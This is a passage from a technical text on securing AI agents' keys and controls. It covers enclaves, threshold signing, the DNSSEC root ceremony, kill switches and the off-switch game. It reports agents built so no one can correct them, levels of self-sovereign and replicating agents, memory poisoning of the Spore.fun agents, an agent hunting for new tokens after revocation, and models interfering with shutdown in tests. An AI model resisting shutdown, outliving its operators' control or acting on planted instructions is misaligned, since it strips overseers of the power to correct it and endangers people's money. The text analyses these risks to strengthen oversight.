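If a server administrator adds a line to the program to copy the key into a file, the program's measurement changes and the key service refuses at step 5. If she intercepts the message in step 6, she can't decrypt it.

None of these checks establishes that the program is any good. If the engineer approves a release program with a bug that lets untested versions through, its attestation will still be valid. The hardware also shifts control of the key from the server's administrator to whoever maintains the list of approved measurements, since that person can have the key released to any program by adding that program to the list.

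Developers have used such hardware in three quite different ways:

| Arrangement | What the hardware protects | Who can change the rules |
|---|---|---|
| The agent asks for signatures | The key | The person who signed the agent's permissions |
| An enclave contains the policy engine | The operator's rules and keys | Whoever can get a new version approved |
| An enclave contains the agent | The agent's program, memory and keys | Whoever can update the program, or nobody |

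### The agent asks and the hardware signs

Many people now log in to websites with a *passkey*, a private key that their phone or laptop keeps in secure hardware. The device signs a login request after the user confirms it, for example with a fingerprint. Each passkey works for only one site, and the browser determines which site sent the request, so a fake site can't trick the user into approving a login to the real one.

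An agent can't confirm a login with a fingerprint, and most agents use ordinary tokens instead. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) proposes a passkey for agents. A program called the authenticator runs outside the agent's account and keeps a separate hardware-protected key for each service the agent uses. The agent can request signatures from the authenticator but never sees the keys.

A person decides what the authenticator may sign. At the ticket company, the on-call engineer would receive a plain-language draft *mandate* on her phone and sign it with her own passkey. The mandate states which services the agent may use, which actions it may take, which actions need fresh approval, the weakest hardware protection she accepts, whether the agent may delegate to a helper, and when the mandate expires. If the agent delegates, the helper's mandate must fall within the agent's own.

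When the agent wants to release a version to staging, the authenticator checks the mandate and signs. The runtime fills in the service's address from the live network connection, so if a planted instruction sends the agent to a fake release service, the real one will reject the resulting signature. For a production release, the authenticator first sends a summary to the engineer's phone, and her approval covers only that request. The release service then repeats most of these checks and confirms that a counter has risen since the last signature. If it hasn't, somebody may have cloned the key, and the service revokes it.

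The authenticator writes a signed record each time it signs or refuses something, which avoids the problem of an agent writing its own audit log. Each record is linked to the one before, and the services receive the latest link. If an administrator stopped the authenticator or deleted a record, others could prove that there was a gap.

Ganesan hasn't built a full version of the design. He compared it with five real incidents and judged that it would have blocked three and contained the other two. One of the three was a 2025 attack in which malicious software packages collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines. That judgement seems sound, because keys held in hardware can't be collected from a disk. His other judgements depend more on how narrowly people write their mandates.

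The design has two weak points on a developer's laptop. First, most desktop operating systems can't prove which program requested a signature, so the authenticator relies on a software check that an intruder with administrator rights can defeat. The second weak point is the engineer. Ganesan expects approval fatigue, and Anthropic's study of paid testers supports that expectation. The engineer's approval may also have the same gap as Jing's early policy gate, because the description she signs may not include a fingerprint of version 214.

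Ganesan's cloud version reduces the first weakness. It releases keys only to an environment with an approved measurement, and each key lasts for one task. He ranks this strongest of four levels of protection, above dedicated hardware on a laptop, a software keystore, and keys in ordinary files. A service could, for example, require the second-highest level and a person's approval before it publishes anything.

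### The operator's rules inside an enclave

A larger system needs more elaborate rules than a mandate. *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (2026) describes a design in which the agent has no standing administrator credentials and can only propose changes. The company's servers accept changes only from a broker. The broker sits in a trusted core with the policy engine, the signing keys and the component that revokes permissions.

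If the ticket company put such a core in an enclave on its rented server, neither an agent that took over the rest of the server nor the cloud provider's staff could rewrite the rules or copy the keys. An engineer who was tired of approval prompts couldn't quietly loosen a rule either, because she would have to build a new version and get its measurement approved. Customers or auditors could use attestation to confirm which version was running.

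All this holds only if the measurement covers the rules. Developers often find it convenient to measure only the policy engine and have it load its rules from a separate file, because they can then change a rule without a new build. But editing that file would not change the attestation, so the rules would be no safer than those in an ordinary permission file. Developers could prevent this by making the engine accept only rules signed by the right person.

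The core also depends on outside information. *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* can detect unsigned or malformed evidence, but not false evidence that a compromised source has properly signed. If an agent controlled the company's test server, it could falsely report that version 214 had passed every test. The policy engine would then apply its rules correctly and release a broken website.

Putting an agent in an enclave doesn't necessarily give it independence. In *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), each agent runs in its own enclave, which confines it and separates it from other agents and the machine underneath. The power to make rules and judge violations lies elsewhere. Other developers have used the same hardware to keep the agent's operator out.

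### TEE_HEE

In October 2024, members of Nous Research and Flashbots, a company that works on Ethereum, gave an AI agent called TEE_HEE sole control of an account on the social network X. They did this because followers of popular AI accounts such as Truth Terminal had no way to know whether a person was writing or choosing the posts. Even if the person running an account promised not to interfere, followers had little reason to trust the promise while that person knew the password.

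The builders therefore arranged not to know the password. They gave the program in the enclave the login details of an email account with no recovery options. The program replaced the email password with one it generated, then did the same for the X account. It also linked the X account to that email address, so a link to reset the X password would go to an inbox that only the program could open. Finally, it removed any phone number, disconnected other apps and ended every open session, because each of these could have given the builders a way back in.

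The cryptocurrency wallet was simpler because control of it depends on a private key, which the program generated in the enclave and never sent out.

Immediately after changing the password, the program requested an attestation containing the X account's name. Because the public code requested this attestation only after completing the takeover, anyone could check that the code's measurement matched the one in the attestation and conclude that the program alone controlled the account. The virtual machine had no administrator login, so its administrator could stop it but not look inside or influence it.

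The attestation didn't cover the language model. The enclave contained the agent's software, memory and credentials, but the model ran elsewhere, and the software reached it through a service called OpenRouter. Nous Research acknowledged that it was trusting OpenRouter to run the model faithfully. Someone who controlled that connection could have dictated every post without learning the password. This setup also meant that an ordinary program, not the model, held the keys and posted what the model wrote.

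The builders could still unplug the machine at any time, and after seven days the program would print the account's credentials in a log they could read. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) describes this as a run during which no developer could act as the agent. For that week, the builders held a restricting key but no releasing key. They could stop TEE_HEE, but they couldn't post as it, spend its money or correct its software. Unplugging the machine before the week ended might also have destroyed the only copy of the passwords.

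### Why builders lock people out

TEE_HEE's builders mainly wanted proof of autonomy, but others want protection from the operator. Hu, Liu and Rong (2025), in *Trustless Autonomy*, interviewed thirteen people with experience of deploying such agents and analysed ten recorded talks. Many of the agents managed money for strangers or issued *memecoins*, cryptocurrencies whose value comes mostly from attention. Investors worry that the people behind these schemes will sell everything and disappear. One developer said that people trust an agent's coin because the agent holds the private keys, so no person can dump it. Another said that depositors need some assurance that nobody has built a back door into the agent. A third valued an agent's ability to carry on with an agreed policy after the people who wrote it have left.

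These concerns are reasonable and aren't limited to cryptocurrency. Saltzer and Schroeder had the same worry about administrators. A hospital's patients or a company's customers might also want proof that staff can't secretly alter an agent's decisions.

However, the concern is secret or selfish interference, and preventing that doesn't require preventing all interference. An operator could publish the measurement of each new version a week before the key service accepts it. Investors who disliked the change could withdraw their money in time, and the operator could still correct the agent. A week is too long to wait for an urgent repair, so the operator would also need some way to pause the agent.

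An agent that nobody can correct is more dangerous when it holds a wallet key. If a cloud token leaks, the provider can cancel it. Algithami (2026), in *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains*, points out that a wallet's private key gives control of the assets to whoever has it, and that nobody can revoke it. Nobody can reverse a completed blockchain transaction either, so if an agent sends its investors' money to the wrong address, the money is lost even if the operator notices a minute later.

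### What happened to Spore.fun's agents

Marvin Tong and the team at Phala Network, which rents out enclaves, launched a more ambitious experiment, Spore.fun, on 25 December 2024. Each agent had its own wallet and X account in an enclave. It issued a memecoin and used the proceeds to pay for its computing. If the coins reached a total value of $500,000, the agent could create offspring with slightly altered settings. If they didn't reach it within a set period, such as fourteen days, the agent was supposed to shut itself down. Phala advertised this as evolution without human intervention.

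People intervened repeatedly. *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) studied four months of the first agent's posts, examined blockchain records and interviewed two of the developers. It found that automated traders bought up new coins the moment an agent launched them, which ruined the launch for everyone else. The developers rewrote the launch procedure twice to stop this, and they also had a switch that could end any agent. The agents produced thirteen descendants over four generations, and by May 2025 only the original was still running, with about $114,000 in its wallet.

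As the patches show, the safety of the keys depends on updates. An enclave can keep a developer from reading an agent's private key, but if she can replace the agent's program, she can install one that sends her the money. One interviewee told Hu and colleagues that his company lets customers control updates with a single key, several people's keys or a vote. If a customer chooses the single key, whoever holds it controls the agent, even if every attestation is valid.

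The agents could also go wrong without any change to their code. They stored every reply they received on X in their memory, inside the enclave, and these memories influenced what they wrote later. The enclave kept administrators out of this memory, but anyone with an X account could add to it by replying. Trolls found that they could make an agent repeat an insult by sending the insult many times. In another case, people posted about "Betty's token" until the agent believed that it owned the coin.

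Two of the agents, Adam and Eve, began with identical code. Within about two weeks, when a developer proposed letting the public help design their offspring, Adam opposed any human involvement and Eve supported it. Hu and Rong attribute this to the agents' different experiences and to chance in how language models produce text, not to any real intention. The two agents' measurements would still have matched. An attestation is therefore a much better guide to the behavior of a simple release program than to that of an agent with a growing memory.

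Even with the enclaves, the agents were still subject to control by others. X limited each account to 2,400 posts a day, required a verified phone number from accounts that used its developer tools, and could suspend accounts it considered inauthentic. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) argues more generally that a wallet doesn't make an agent independent, because people can still shut down the model or the servers it relies on.

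*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is an attempt to define what independence would mean. A *self-sovereign agent* would obtain and spend the resources it needs to keep running, and act without continuing human participation. The paper describes four levels:

| Level | What the agent can do | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carry out long tasks with accounts and computing that a sponsor provides | The sponsor ends the process or revokes the credentials |
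| 2. Self-funded | Control its own money and earn at least as much as it costs to run | The host shuts down the machine, however much money the agent has |
| 3. Replicating | Keep going through copies on other machines | People remove copies faster than new ones appear |
| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Also change its own methods and code as conditions change | Removal as at level 3, against an agent that adapts to it |

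TEE_HEE was probably at level 1. Spore.fun's agents came close to level 2, but Qu, Zhao and colleagues consider such agents fragile because most depend on memecoins for income. They wrote in April 2026 that fully self-sovereign agents didn't yet exist, and presented the levels as a way to analyse the risk, not as a design to follow. None of the levels requires an enclave. An enclave prevents people from taking an agent's keys, but an agent at level 1 or 2 still stops when someone switches off its machine.

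### Attacks on the hardware

In 2025, researchers published three attacks on enclaves, named Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. Each requires physical access to the computer and uses a device between the processor and its memory. The Hacker News (2025) reported that WireTap mainly exposes secrets and costs about $1,000 to set up, while Battering RAM mainly undermines the enclave's integrity and costs less than $50. These two work on an older type of memory, while TEE.fail also works on the type in current servers.

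*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that the equipment for the third attack cost under $1,000, while earlier work had put the price of such a setup at about $170,000. The researchers extracted the secret that underlies attestation from an Intel machine whose status was fully up to date, and could then produce valid attestations for programs that weren't running in an enclave. If a thief did this to the ticket company, the attestation would pass the key service's check at step 5, and the service would send the production key to a program whose memory the thief could read.

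Intel and AMD say their enclaves aren't designed to resist attacks of this kind. Intel's security announcement, *TEE.fail* (2025), repeats the company's position on the two earlier attacks. According to SC Media, neither manufacturer planned to issue a fix, and Chuang and colleagues report that Intel can't repair the memory encryption in existing chips with an update. The security writer Bruce Schneier objected in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) that physical access is exactly the threat enclaves are supposed to guard against.

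How much this matters depends on who has physical access to the machine. The ticket company's server is in a guarded data centre, where an outsider would have trouble attaching anything to it. The company still has to trust the cloud provider's staff and physical security, but the enclave protects it from attacks over the network and from its own agent. Many blockchain projects, by contrast, let anyone contribute a machine that passes attestation. They use enclaves so that nobody has to trust the machine's owner, but the owner has physical access and unlimited time to attack it.

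The attack is therefore most damaging to agents that claim to be free of their operators. Chuang and colleagues broke the protection of applications built on dstack, the framework that TEE_HEE ran on. An operator with the same equipment could forge the kind of proof that TEE_HEE offered its followers and write the agent's posts himself.

Some blockchain projects have responded by checking that a processor is in a secure data centre, or by accepting only particular processors known to be in safe places. Both remedies should help considerably, but they require users to trust a data centre again, which is part of what these projects wanted to avoid.

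### Nobody left to correct the agent

The main objection to locking people out would remain even if the hardware were flawless. Language models make mistakes and can be misled, and Hu and colleagues point out that the features that stop a dishonest operator from tampering with an agent also stop an honest one from repairing it. One developer they interviewed compared the arrangement to "putting nuclear codes in a vulnerable database". Another warned that it is hard to prove an agent has shut down for good and won't restart elsewhere.

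Hu and colleagues add that an off switch would defeat the purpose, because it would keep a person in control. This seems too strong, since TEE_HEE's builders could switch it off and followers still had evidence that no builder was writing the posts. Someone who can only stop an agent can't impersonate it or spend its money. A dishonest operator could still abuse the switch, for instance by betting that the agent's coin would fall and then turning the agent off, but that is less dangerous than being able to empty the agent's wallet.

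But if the only copy of the wallet's key is in the enclave, switching the agent off may also lock up its investors' money for good. A breakdown of the machine could do the same. An operator can guard against this with a backup, but whoever holds it can use the key without the agent.

Owners can also die or lose their keys. Hu and Fangting (2026), in *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, imagine agents that keep trading after this happens, with nobody answerable for them or able to stop them. Their thought experiment is written as a technical standard from 2035 that requires every agent to have a human owner and a named heir. They then look for ways to defeat this rule. In their scenarios, thieves bribe witnesses to declare a living owner dead, and eventually an agent poses as a human heir and inherits itself. Each fix requires another registrar, notary or court, the kind of institution that blockchains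 were supposed to make unnecessary.

The ticket company has no reason to take such risks. It wants to keep the production key away from the agent and from any employee acting alone, but it also needs somebody who can step in when version 214 charges every customer twice. An enclave that enforces the company's own rules would meet both needs, provided that approving changes to those rules doesn't depend on one engineer, who could make a mistake, take a bribe or be on holiday when the company needs her.

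## Does splitting a key among several holders solve the problem?

A threshold scheme splits a key among n holders so that any k of them can use it together, but fewer cannot. If three people at the ticket company hold shares and any two are enough, no engineer can loosen a rule alone, and the company can still use the key if one holder is unavailable.

### Splitting a number with a straight line

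Adi Shamir published the best-known method in *How to Share a Secret* (1979). To a computer, a key is just a large number, but suppose it is 7. For k = 2, the company picks a random line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as

y = 7 + 3x.

The first holder receives the line's height at x = 1, which is 10. The second receives its height at x = 2, which is 13, and the third its height at x = 3, which is 16. Any two holders can recover the key because two points determine a line. For example, the first and third holders can work out that the line rises by 6 over two steps, or 3 per step, so the key, which is the line's height at x = 0, is 10 - 3 = 7. A single holder can't work out the key, because a line through one point can meet the vertical axis at any height.

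With ordinary numbers, a holder can still learn something about the key from one share. If the first holder knows that the line slopes upwards, she knows that the key is less than 10. Shamir therefore used remainders after division by a prime number. With the prime 11, the shares become 10, 2 and 5. Exactly one slope fits the first holder's share for each of the 11 possible keys, so she can learn nothing about the key from her share, however powerful her computer is.

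For k = 3 the company would use a parabola, which takes three points to determine, and higher thresholds need curves of higher degree. The company can also replace the shares without changing the key by drawing a new random line through the same point on the axis. An old share and a new one can't be combined to recover the key. But two former holders who kept their old shares could still recover it, so the company has to make sure people destroy their old shares.

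Shamir also noted that one person can hold several shares. In his example, three shares are needed to sign a company's cheques, and the president gets three, each vice-president two and each executive one. The president can sign alone, so the number of shares needed can be higher than the number of people who have to agree.

### Using the key without putting it back together

When two holders pool their shares, the whole key exists on some computer. Anyone who controls that computer, including an agent, could copy the key and never need the holders again. *Threshold signing* avoids this by letting each holder compute part of a signature from her own share.

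This is possible because, on the line, the key equals twice the first holder's share minus the second's (2 × 10 − 13 = 7). To multiply the key by 5, each of the two holders multiplies her own share by 5 and announces the result, which is 50 for the first and 65 for the second. Twice 50 minus 65 is 35, which is 5 × 7, and neither holder has revealed her share directly.

This toy version isn't secure, because anyone can divide 35 by 5. Real schemes hide each contribution behind a fresh random number. In a Schnorr signature, a common type, the signer computes

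z = r + c·s,

where s is the private key, r is a random number used once, and c is a number computed from the message and a public value derived from r. The formula involves only addition and multiplication, so holders who each have a share of s and a share of r can compute their parts separately and add them up. FROST, a scheme that Chelsea Komlo and Ian Goldberg published in 2020, works this way and takes two rounds of messages.

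Organisations also use two other arrangements that have the same k-of-n rule but keep the key in different places:

| Arrangement | Where the whole key exists | What each holder contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Reassembly | On the computer that combines the shares | A share of the key |
| Threshold signing | Nowhere, if the holders also generate it jointly | Part of one signature |
| Shared activation | In a hardware security module, all the time | A card that helps unlock the module |
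| Multisignature | There is no single key | A complete signature with her own key |

With a multisignature, the service that receives the request counts the signatures and can see who signed. A FROST signature looks the same whichever holders produced it, so a company needs a separate record to find out who approved a bad change.

### A ceremony for the internet's root key

Several people must act together to use one of the internet's most important keys. The domain name system (DNS) translates names such as example.com into numerical addresses. Digital signatures let software check that nobody has altered DNS answers, and trust in those signatures starts from the *root key signing key*. PTI operates this key and is an affiliate of ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet names. Verisign holds a second key, which signs the list of top-level domains such as .com. About four times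 a year, people meet and use the root key signing key to sign the keys that Verisign will use for the next three months.

PTI's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) requires at least seven people in four roles for access to the root key. A typical ceremony goes roughly like this:

1. A ceremony administrator and an internal witness enter the safe room together. Neither can get in alone.
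2. Two safe controllers open two safes. One contains the hardware security modules, and the other contains safe-deposit boxes.
3. Three of the site's seven *crypto officers* open their own boxes with metal keys and take out smartcards in numbered, tamper-evident bags.
4. The officers insert their cards into the module one at a time, which activates the key.
5. The administrator loads Verisign's new keys. The participants check that these are the keys Verisign sent, and the module signs them.
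6. The officers deactivate the module, preferably with cards that they didn't use to activate it. This also tests the other cards.
7. Everything goes back into sealed bags and safes. The administrator stores one copy of the logs with the equipment and another off-site.

The administrator follows a written script, and the witness notes the time of each step and any departure from it. The organisers publish the script and stream the ceremony on video, so people who don't trust anyone in the room can still check what happened.

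The crypto officers come from outside PTI, ICANN and Verisign, and nobody may hold more than one trusted role. People who control the root key may not also control Verisign's key, and auditors may control neither. The cards matter much more than the PIN, because IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) sets the PIN of every card to 11223344 and prints it in a public document. (IANA is the name under which PTI publishes its rules.)

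PTI keeps encrypted backups of the root key. A different group, seven *recovery key share holders* around the world, holds shares of the key that decrypts them, and any five can reconstruct that key. The higher threshold makes sense, because anyone with both a backup and the decryption key could use the root key on any computer, away from the safes and cameras.

PTI keeps the list of officers and share holders, and a committee of PTI and ICANN representatives can amend the rules, so the officers and share holders don't administer the arrangement themselves. Three officers can refuse to take part in a ceremony, but they can't choose their successors. The main limit on PTI is that it has to make such changes in public.

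Sixteen audits in a row have found no exceptions in PTI's handling of the key, according to IANA (2026). That is good evidence that people follow the procedure, though an audit can't easily detect officers who secretly agree to break it.

### The key change of October 2026

Changing the root key is much harder than using it, because software all over the internet has to receive the new one. Resolvers, the computers that look up names for users, keep a copy of the public half of the root key. If a resolver checks signatures but lacks the right key, it rejects every answer, and its users effectively lose internet access.

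ICANN planned the first key change for October 2017 but postponed it for a year because data suggested that many operators weren't ready. *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (Wessels and Arends, 2026) explains that ICANN then planned to change the key every three years. The pandemic disrupted that plan, and PTI had to retire a key it generated in 2023 because the manufacturer of the hardware that held it was about to end support.

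PTI generated the current key in April 2024 and published its public half on 11 January 2025. Most resolvers trust a new root key automatically once they have seen it, properly signed, for 30 days. By July 2026, more than 95% of the resolvers that report their keys had adopted it, according to ICANN's *Preparing for the Root Zone KSK Rollover* (2026). Branscombe's *Key change* (2026) predicted that most people would never notice the change, except perhaps where AI-written code had set up its own DNS configuration.

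The new key took over on 11 October 2026. Four days later, ICANN announced that the change had gone as planned, though it was still assessing problems reported on some systems, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026) by JPRS, Japan's domain registry. PTI will revoke the old key on 11 January 2027. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies* schedules the old key's deletion to begin that April, three years after PTI generated the new one.

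Most companies would need much less time. Perhaps a dozen services trust the ticket company's key, and an engineer could update them in an afternoon. But if she has never practised the change, she may discover during an emergency that one of them has the old key written into its code.

### When the holders can't use the key

The root ceremonies have had more trouble with access than with dishonesty. In February 2020, the lock on one of the safes in California failed the day before a ceremony. A locksmith had to drill the safe open, and the ceremony took place four days late. Adding more officers would not have helped, because their cards would have been in the same safe.

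Two months later, the pandemic kept the officers at home. Several sent their deposit-box keys to staff, who opened the boxes while the officers watched by video. The staff also produced nine months' worth of signatures instead of three, so that the next ceremony could wait. IANA had revised its policy earlier that April to allow this. These were sensible emergency measures, but the organisation's own staff temporarily held the metal keys that outsiders normally hold as a check on it.

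Because a lockout can last a long time, PTI keeps signatures in reserve. If the root key were found to be lost at the start of a ceremony, Verisign would still have signatures for at least 33 days. PTI would generate a replacement within 48 hours, and resolver operators would get at least 30 days to install it.

In its 2025 election, the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), whose members study this kind of problem, used a voting system that encrypts the ballots, and split the decryption key among three trustees. Decryption required all three parts, so that no two trustees could together read people's votes. One trustee permanently lost his part, so the association couldn't count the votes. It declared the election void, ran it again and said that it would require only two of the three parts in future.

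The root operator checks for this sort of loss by requiring each recovery share holder to prove every year that she still has her shares. If the IACR had asked its trustees to decrypt a test ballot just before voting closed, it might have learned of the loss earlier, but no test could have recovered the missing part.

### The price of each threshold

A higher threshold makes misuse harder and lockout more likely. To see by how much, suppose that each share has a 5% chance of falling into the wrong hands (whether by theft, bribery or deception) and, separately, a 5% chance of being lost. Suppose also that what happens to one share has no bearing on the others. With a compromise probability of p, the chance of misuse is

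Σ C(n, i) pⁱ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the n holders. Lockout happens when fewer than k shares are left, so the same formula gives its probability if the sum starts at n − k + 1 and p is the chance of loss.

| Shares needed | Chance of misuse | Chance of lockout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.0125% | 14.3% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.73% | 0.73% |
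| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 3 of 7 | 0.38% | 0.0006% |
| 5 of 7 | 0.0006% | 0.38% |

On these assumptions, the IACR's original rule had about a one in seven chance of ending in lockout. Requiring only two of the three shares cuts that chance by a factor of about 20 but makes misuse 58 times as likely. The original rule needed a better way to look after the shares, but it was defensible because the association could repeat an election, while members couldn't take back votes that two trustees had secretly read.

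Adding holders also makes misuse more likely. Going from 3 of 5 to 3 of 7 almost eliminates lockout, but it triples the chance of misuse because an attacker has more people to try. A second site has a similar effect. The root has separate officers at its sites in California and Virginia. With two groups of seven, the chance that at least one group contains three compromised officers is about 0.75%.

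The root therefore doesn't rely on the officers alone. PTI designed its combinations of people so that the chance of finding a group willing to collude would be less than one in a million, assuming that 5% of trusted people are dishonest. The chance that at least three of the seven officers are dishonest is 0.38%, or about one in 270. An attacker also needs an administrator, a witness and, for each safe, one of its two controllers, at least one of whom will be dishonest 9.75% of the time. If only one person could serve as administrator and only one as witness, the overall chance would be about one in 11 million. With four people eligible for each of those roles, it would be slightly above one in a million. So the claim is plausible, but most of the protection comes from the safes and the staff who open them.

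The calculation also assumes that people become dishonest independently of one another. The staff at the root share an employer, and the outside officers belong to a fairly small community of internet engineers. A manager's order or a government's demand could affect several of them at once.

### One false screen

In February 2025, thieves whom the FBI identified as North Korean took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, whose wallet required several people's signatures. They got the signatures without stealing the signers' keys, by breaking into the company that supplied the wallet's software and changing its web page. The signers saw what looked like a routine transfer between Bybit's own accounts, but the transaction they signed replaced the program that controlled the wallet, which gave the thieves everything in it.

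The signers had separate keys but all relied on the same page. Each also had a hardware device that showed the real transaction, but as code that a person couldn't easily interpret. If c is the chance that something deceives all the holders at once, and m is the chance of misuse from separate failures, the total is

c + (1 − c)m.

With c at 1%, the chance of misuse under a 3-of-7 rule rises from 0.38% to 1.4%. Raising the threshold to 5 of 7 reduces it only to about 1%, and adding more signers cannot bring it below 1%.

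A second way to check what they were signing would have helped Bybit's signers. At the root ceremony, participants compare a fingerprint of Verisign's keys with one that Verisign has supplied separately, so a false display on the ceremony's laptop would go unnoticed only if it matched a record that the laptop doesn't control. The ticket company's approvers could likewise read a copy of a new rules file, compute its fingerprint on their own computers, and compare the result with the fingerprint they are about to sign.

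This matters even more if an agent prepares the request. Suppose the deployment agent drafts a rule change, writes a summary and sends both to the three managers who hold shares of the key. All three may approve the change after reading only the summary. The agent has no share, but an error or deception in its summary could have the same result as if the agent held all three. Operators should therefore consider who controls the information the holders see, as well as who holds the shares.

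### Could an AI system hold a share?

Nothing in the mathematics of key splitting prevents an AI system from holding a share. A share is a number that a runtime or a hardware security module can store, and a model can decide when to use it. Whether this is safe depends mainly on how many of the shares could fail for the same reason.

Suppose copies of one model hold some of the shares in a 3-of-7 scheme, and people hold the rest on the same terms as before. There is a 5% chance that the copies all fail together.

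| Shares held by copies of the model | Chance of misuse | Chance of lockout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38% | 0.0006% |
| 2 | 1.2% | 0.006% |
| 3 | 5% | 0.07% |

If copies of the model hold three shares, they form a quorum and can act without any person, like the president in Shamir's example. The scheme still appears to require three approvals, but one planted instruction that persuades the model can produce all three, and the other four holders cannot stop it. Lockout also becomes more than a hundred times as likely, because a single outage can remove three shares.

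The 5% is only an assumption, and an operator won't know the true rate for a new model. With a single AI share, the chance of misuse ranges only from 0.22% if the model never fails to 3.3% if it always misuses its share, because two of the six people would still have to misuse theirs. With an AI quorum, the chance of misuse is never lower than the model's own failure rate, so an attack that always fooled the model would always succeed.

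An AI system with one share also can't block the people, since any three of the other six holders can act without it. Giving it one share is therefore a fairly safe way to let it take part, provided it doesn't also propose the changes or write the summaries that the others read.

Using different models for the three shares would be better than using copies of one model, but the benefit would probably be limited because models from different companies can make similar mistakes. Operators could adapt a rule from the root, where the crypto officers must be independent of the organisations that run it, by counting all AI holders as one towards the threshold. At least two people would then have to take part in every use of a 3-of-7 key.

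An agent must also have no say in who the holders are. If a company gave a share to every agent on a team, an agent that could add others to the team could create its own quorum. Model upgrades are a less obvious problem, because the share stays in the runtime's storage when the company replaces the model. The new model then inherits a share that its predecessor received after testing. The company should treat an upgrade like the departure of a crypto officer and decide again whether the new model should get a share.

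### Rare decisions and routine ones

Key ceremonies work because they are rare. IANA requires the operator to be able to hold one at 30 days' notice, and the participants have weeks to study the script. Coding agents ask for approval far too often for each request to get a ceremony. Requiring three approvers would have turned the 720 approval requests in OpenAI's sample into 2,160 separate judgements.

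A threshold also adds little protection when approvers are hurried. Anthropic's paid testers refused a dangerous command only 13.6% of the time. If three such people judged independently and all had to approve, a dangerous command would get through 64% of the time. If any three approvals from seven such people were enough, it would get through more than 99.9% of the time, because a k-of-n scheme counts approvals and ignores refusals. A company that expects its approvers to catch mistakes should let one refusal halt the request until someone investigates.

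The root system handles the difference in pace by using two keys. Verisign uses one for everyday signing, and the ceremony's participants use the other, the root key, only to approve which everyday key is valid for the next quarter. Each root key signature is valid for at most 21 days, so even a bad decision would lapse fairly soon.

The ticket company could copy this structure. Three of five people would approve the release rules once a quarter, after reading them properly, and the policy engine would apply those rules to every request in between. Each approval would expire at the end of the quarter, so a rule that nobody renewed would stop granting access. An AI system could reasonably hold one of the five shares.

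Such a schedule would be too slow to stop an agent that is deleting customer records. PTI allows itself 48 hours to produce an emergency key, which is quick for a procedure involving safes and people in several countries. But an agent can empty a database in seconds, so the company can't wait for three people to agree before stopping it.

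## Who should be able to switch an AI system off?

One person should be able to stop the ticket company's agent alone. But a complete stop takes several actions, and someone who can do one of them can't always do the others.

### What has to stop

Suppose the deployment agent starts deleting customer records at two in the morning. The on-call engineer has to do five things:

1. End the agent's process, so that the model makes no more tool calls.
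2. Revoke the tokens the agent already holds, in case a script or a helper has a copy.
3. Block new tokens, so that the agent can't simply log in again.
4. Stop any helpers, copies and scheduled jobs that the agent has started.
5. Put unfinished work into a safe state, for example by returning the site to version 213.

Ending the process isn't enough, because it doesn't recall a command the cloud provider has already accepted. Many servers also run a program that restarts anything that crashes, which might include the agent. Revoking the tokens while the agent keeps running may lead it to look for others, as the one at PocketOS did. The engineer should therefore have one command that does the first three things together.

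The last item takes the most preparation. If she stops the agent halfway through a change to the database, the site may be unable to sell tickets. The company can reduce this risk by dividing each release into small steps that either finish completely or have no effect, so that a stop always falls between two steps.

### A manual switch and what it leaves running

Okta sells software that manages logins, and one of its products gives each AI agent an identity record. The sales datasheet from Okta promises "an instant kill switch" that prevents new token requests and future authorisations. The company's support page describes what an administrator actually does:

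1. She disables the agent's record.
2. She disables the application linked to it.
3. She disables the authorization server, which issues the agent's tokens.

After all three steps, the agent can't get new tokens. Its existing tokens keep working until they expire, unless the administrator also revokes them. If other programs get their tokens from the same authorization server, the third step presumably cuts them off too.

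According to a newer Okta help page, deactivating an agent also blocks requests that use unexpired tokens if those requests pass through Okta's Agent Gateway. But deactivation leaves the agent's credentials in place, and deleting an agent in Okta doesn't delete it at the company that hosts it.

So this switch mostly covers the third item on the engineer's list, and the second if she revokes tokens or uses the gateway. None of the documented steps ends the agent's process, cancels its scheduled jobs or repairs a half-finished release. An agent that has found a cloud token in a file could keep using it, because Okta didn't issue that token. The switch is still useful, but a company that relied on it alone would leave the agent running with fewer permissions.

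### The off-switch game

An agent can't interfere with a switch that is out of its reach. But access controls have gaps, and some models have interfered with shutdown in tests, so it also matters whether an agent has a reason to keep people from stopping it.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies this with a simple model. A robot aims to do what is best for a person but doesn't know exactly what that is, so it is uncertain how valuable a particular action would be to her. It can take the action immediately without consulting her, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off.

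Suppose the deployment agent thinks that releasing version 214 is worth +10 to the company with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. If it acts, the expected value is

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.

If the agent switches itself off, the value is 0. If it defers to an engineer who always judges correctly, she allows a good release and stops a bad one, so the value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. The agent does best by leaving the switch alone, because it learns from her decision whether the release is good.

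Now suppose she makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whether the release is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

0.6 × 10(1 − e) − 0.4 × 10e = 6 − 10e.

This falls to 2, the value of acting, when *e* reaches 0.4. By the same calculation, an agent with confidence *p* of at least one half gains by deferring only if *e* is less than 1 − *p*, meaning that the person is wrong less often than the agent expects to be.

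| Agent's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect person | Deferring pays if she errs in fewer than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% of cases |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% of cases |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% of cases |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | Never |

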